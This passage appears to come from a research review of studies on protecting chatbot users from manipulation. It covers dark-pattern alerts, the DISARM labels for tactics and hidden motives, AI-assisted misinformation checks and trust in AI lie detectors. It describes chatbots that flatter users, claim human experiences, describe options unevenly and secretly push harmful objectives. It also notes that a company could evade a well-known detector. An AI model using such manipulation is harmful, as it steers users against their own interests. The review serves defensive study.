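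The experiment was too small to rank the kinds of help. Alerts that users could dismiss did about six points better than briefings, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Alerts that required a reply did not differ significantly from dismissible ones, so the results give no reason to think that forcing people to write something adds protection.

Flagging may also be a poor measure of noticing for people who got alerts, because they had little reason to flag a dark pattern the dog had already named. But they didn't report more manipulation afterwards either. When asked to rate how present dark patterns had been on a scale from 1 to 7, people with dismissible alerts averaged 3.1 and people without help averaged 3.5.

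#### Flattery and other patterns

Participants flagged only 4.0% of the sycophantic replies and followed 77.0% of the suggestions in them. They flagged 14.0% of the replies in which the chatbot claimed human experiences, such as remembering the smell of bread, but still followed 73.3% of the suggestions in those replies. They followed the steering least often, 29.3% of the time, when the chatbot described two named options unevenly.

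These compliance rates can't be compared as measures of harm. In the hotel case, one option was worse on price and rating. In the flattery case, the chatbot paid a compliment and then made a suggestion, such as a sightseeing tip, that may have been sensible, so people who accepted it didn't necessarily lose anything.

#### Better judgment or more distrust?

The experiment had no honest adviser for comparison, and the paper doesn't report the choices participants made after neutral replies. The alerts may therefore have helped people reject bad suggestions or made them reject suggestions in general.

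Many alerts were misplaced. In the group that could dismiss them, the program flagged an average of 8.7 of the 10 scripted dark patterns but also 4.1 of the 18 neutral replies, so about a third of the alerts concerned replies that were meant to be honest. Human coders found a dark pattern in only 2% of the neutral replies they checked. If people became more cautious after every alert, they probably became more cautious about some good advice too.

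### Naming the tactic and the motive

Smith and colleagues gave users much more detail. Their interface, DISARM, first appears after the chatbot's third reply, with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply labels the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users can open the reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, how it might affect them and the hidden objective it may serve. A running summary covers the whole conversation.

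All 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot that secretly pursued a harmful objective, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money toward risky decisions. Their beliefs moved 15.3 points toward the objective on a 100-point scale without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. The 95% interval for the difference is about 8 to 16 points.

This result is much clearer than those for "Sponsored" labels on books or for disclosing a bank's interest in its chatbot's advice. DISARM may have worked better because it showed people which phrase to discount and what it was meant to steer them toward. But the studies of books and funds measured choices, while the DISARM study measured beliefs.

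DISARM lowered participants' ratings of how ethical the chatbot was by 0.85 standard deviations, but their intention to act on its advice by only 0.52. Participants who had DISARM continued the conversation without pushback in 40.5% of their messages, disputed the chatbot's arguments in 28.4%, and challenged its motives in 4.6%.

The study provides little evidence that DISARM taught people to notice manipulation. Participants who had it rated the advice as more biased (5.55 out of 7, compared with 4.30), but the interface had already told them the chatbot was manipulating them, so their ratings mainly show that they believed the labels. The researchers could have tested whether participants had learned anything by giving them a second manipulative chatbot without labels.

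Smith and colleagues' study had no honest adviser either, so general distrust could also explain the smaller change in belief. After the researchers revealed the chatbot's objective, both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than they had before the study. The belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had used DISARM.

### Can software recognise hidden motives?

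DISARM's labels came from the manipulative chatbot itself, which had to write a plan before each reply. The plan named at most one tactic and one hidden incentive, and the interface turned it into labels. A company that secretly steers its customers is unlikely to share such a plan.

Smith and colleagues also tried to produce the labels from the conversation alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies by hand, and a language model labelled the replies too. They compared the labels using *kappa*, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

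κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The two researchers agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49), and the model hardly agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11). The 78% reduction therefore shows what labels could achieve with a nearly perfect detector, which nobody had. The researchers' disagreement is a further obstacle to building one, because a developer needs reliable examples to train and test a detector.

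AI Watchdog's program did much better, and matched the script on about 80% of replies during the experiment. Two human coders also agreed well on whether a dark pattern was present (a kappa of 0.78). But the program's task was easier, because it looked for only five patterns, which the chatbot had been told to make recognisable, while Smith and colleagues' chatbot chose from 17 tactics and tried to be subtle.

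The detector's instructions also closely matched the chatbot's. For example, the researchers told the chatbot to describe one hotel in several sentences and the other in a single sentence, and they told the detector to look for that pattern. A company with something to hide could avoid any pattern that a well-known detector looks for.

Results also depend heavily on which model does the detecting. Before their experiment, Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested nine open models on 90 replies, and the models agreed with the script on 40% to 92% of them. The worst model caught every dark pattern, but it also flagged 54 of the 60 neutral replies. The best model agreed with the script less often in the experiment itself, partly because the researchers had picked it for its high score in the trial.

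### Asking an AI system for help

People can also ask an AI system to help them judge whether something is true. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) studied how well people judge news after that help stops in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*. The 67 participants attended three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with GPT-4o and judged them again. They then judged new items without help. Each item was a headline with an image, so the study tested more than the ability to judge text.

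The discussions raised accuracy by an average of 21.3 percentage points. Participants corrected 81% of their wrong answers and abandoned about 1% of their right ones, which implies that accuracy rose from roughly 73% to 94%.

That is an optimistic estimate of what such help can do, because the AI system was right about every item. The researchers had removed the six of the original 55 that it got wrong. People who accept corrections this readily might also accept false ones, and deceptive AI explanations misled people in the earlier experiment with headlines.

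#### Does relying on AI weaken people's own judgment?

When participants judged new items straight after the discussions, their accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower in week 4 than in the first session. They became worse at recognising fake items, while their accuracy on real ones hardly changed. Rani and colleagues suggest that using AI may make people worse at detecting misinformation in the long run.

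The study doesn't establish this, because it had no group that judged the same number of items without AI. Participants may have become tired or bored by the third session. Their accuracy at the start of each session is a better guide to lasting skill, since they had been away from the AI system for about two weeks. This starting accuracy was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than at the beginning of the study, a difference that could be due to chance.

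However, participants showed no sign of having learned to detect fakes on their own, though many thought they had. The researchers classified 18 of the 67 as people who began sceptical of the AI system and gradually gained confidence in it. One complained at first that it didn't cite its sources, but said four weeks later that they had learned from it to check several credible sources.

An AI system might teach more by asking questions than by giving answers. When the AI asked guiding questions, participants tended to do better when they later judged fake items without its help (a correlation of 0.29). This evidence is weak because the researchers examined many conversational strategies, and some would appear to work by chance. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which AI feedback phrased as questions improved people's judgment more than explanations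 did.

### When people reject a correct warning

A reliable detector helps only if people believe it. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge true and false personal stories about events such as car accidents and surgery. Each story came with a prediction and a confidence score, supposedly from an AI lie detector. The detector was right 54% of the time for some participants and 89% for others.

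People followed the accurate detector more than the inaccurate one. But they departed further from its predictions when it was more confident, especially when it classified someone as lying. Their changes either made the predictions less accurate or didn't help.

This may be partly because someone whose own answer is near the middle of the scale is always further from a very confident prediction than from a hesitant one. That doesn't explain why people resisted predictions of lying more than predictions of honesty, though. Loconte and colleagues point to people's overconfidence in their ability to detect lies, their default assumption that others are honest, and the social cost of calling someone a liar.

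They also describe an experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021), in which software was right 69% of the time on its own, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule its judgments. In another, by von Schenk and colleagues (2024), people who chose to see an algorithm's prediction followed its accusations more often than people who were shown it automatically. Those who chose to see it may already have been suspicious.

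These accusations were all against people, and it may be easier to believe that a chatbot is deceptive, since a false accusation wouldn't hurt it. When Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 participants while designing DISARM, none rejected a label outright, and several said the labels matched what they had already sensed. But those labels came from the chatbot's own plan, and users might be less accepting of a detector that was often wrong.

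### Noticing without resisting, and resisting without noticing

It would be easier to say how much noticing protects people if researchers measured detection, belief and behaviour in the same experiment. These studies each leave out at least part of the picture:

| Help | Detection | Belief | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning and correction (Spearing and colleagues) | Not measured | Less influence with a correction, least with both | Not measured |
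| Dismissible alerts (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | No clear change | Not measured | Fewer steered suggestions followed |
| Labels for tactics and motives (Smith and colleagues) | Advice seemed more biased, but the labels had said so | 78% less change | Weaker intention to follow the advice |
| Discussion with an AI system (Rani and colleagues) | No lasting improvement | Most wrong judgments corrected | Not measured |

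People can notice steering and follow it anyway. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that in the shopping experiment by Werner and colleagues, participants who correctly recognised that an assistant was steering them still often chose the promoted option. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, people who recognised a chatbot's political bias shifted their views about as much as those who didn't.

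AI Watchdog's results are only weak evidence that noticing fails to protect people. Participants flagged the chatbot's claims to human experience more often than any other pattern and still followed most of the suggestions that came with them. But 86% of the replies containing these claims went unflagged, so the people who followed the suggestions may not have noticed the claims. To show whether noticing helped, the paper would have to report how often participants followed suggestions in the replies they had flagged.

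People who notice that an adviser is steering them aren't always wrong to follow its advice, since steered advice can still be good. They also need to know how much to discount the advice and what to choose instead. This may be why Pennycook and colleagues found that recognising a manipulative technique didn't by itself help people tell true from false.

The alerts produced the opposite pattern. People followed the steering less but did not report more manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that a quick warning may change behaviour without much conscious thought, though they didn't test this. Participants may also have paused and checked the facts. Both hotels had links to their Google listings, so anyone who looked could see that the recommended one cost more and had a lower rating, even if they noticed nothing odd in the chatbot's description.
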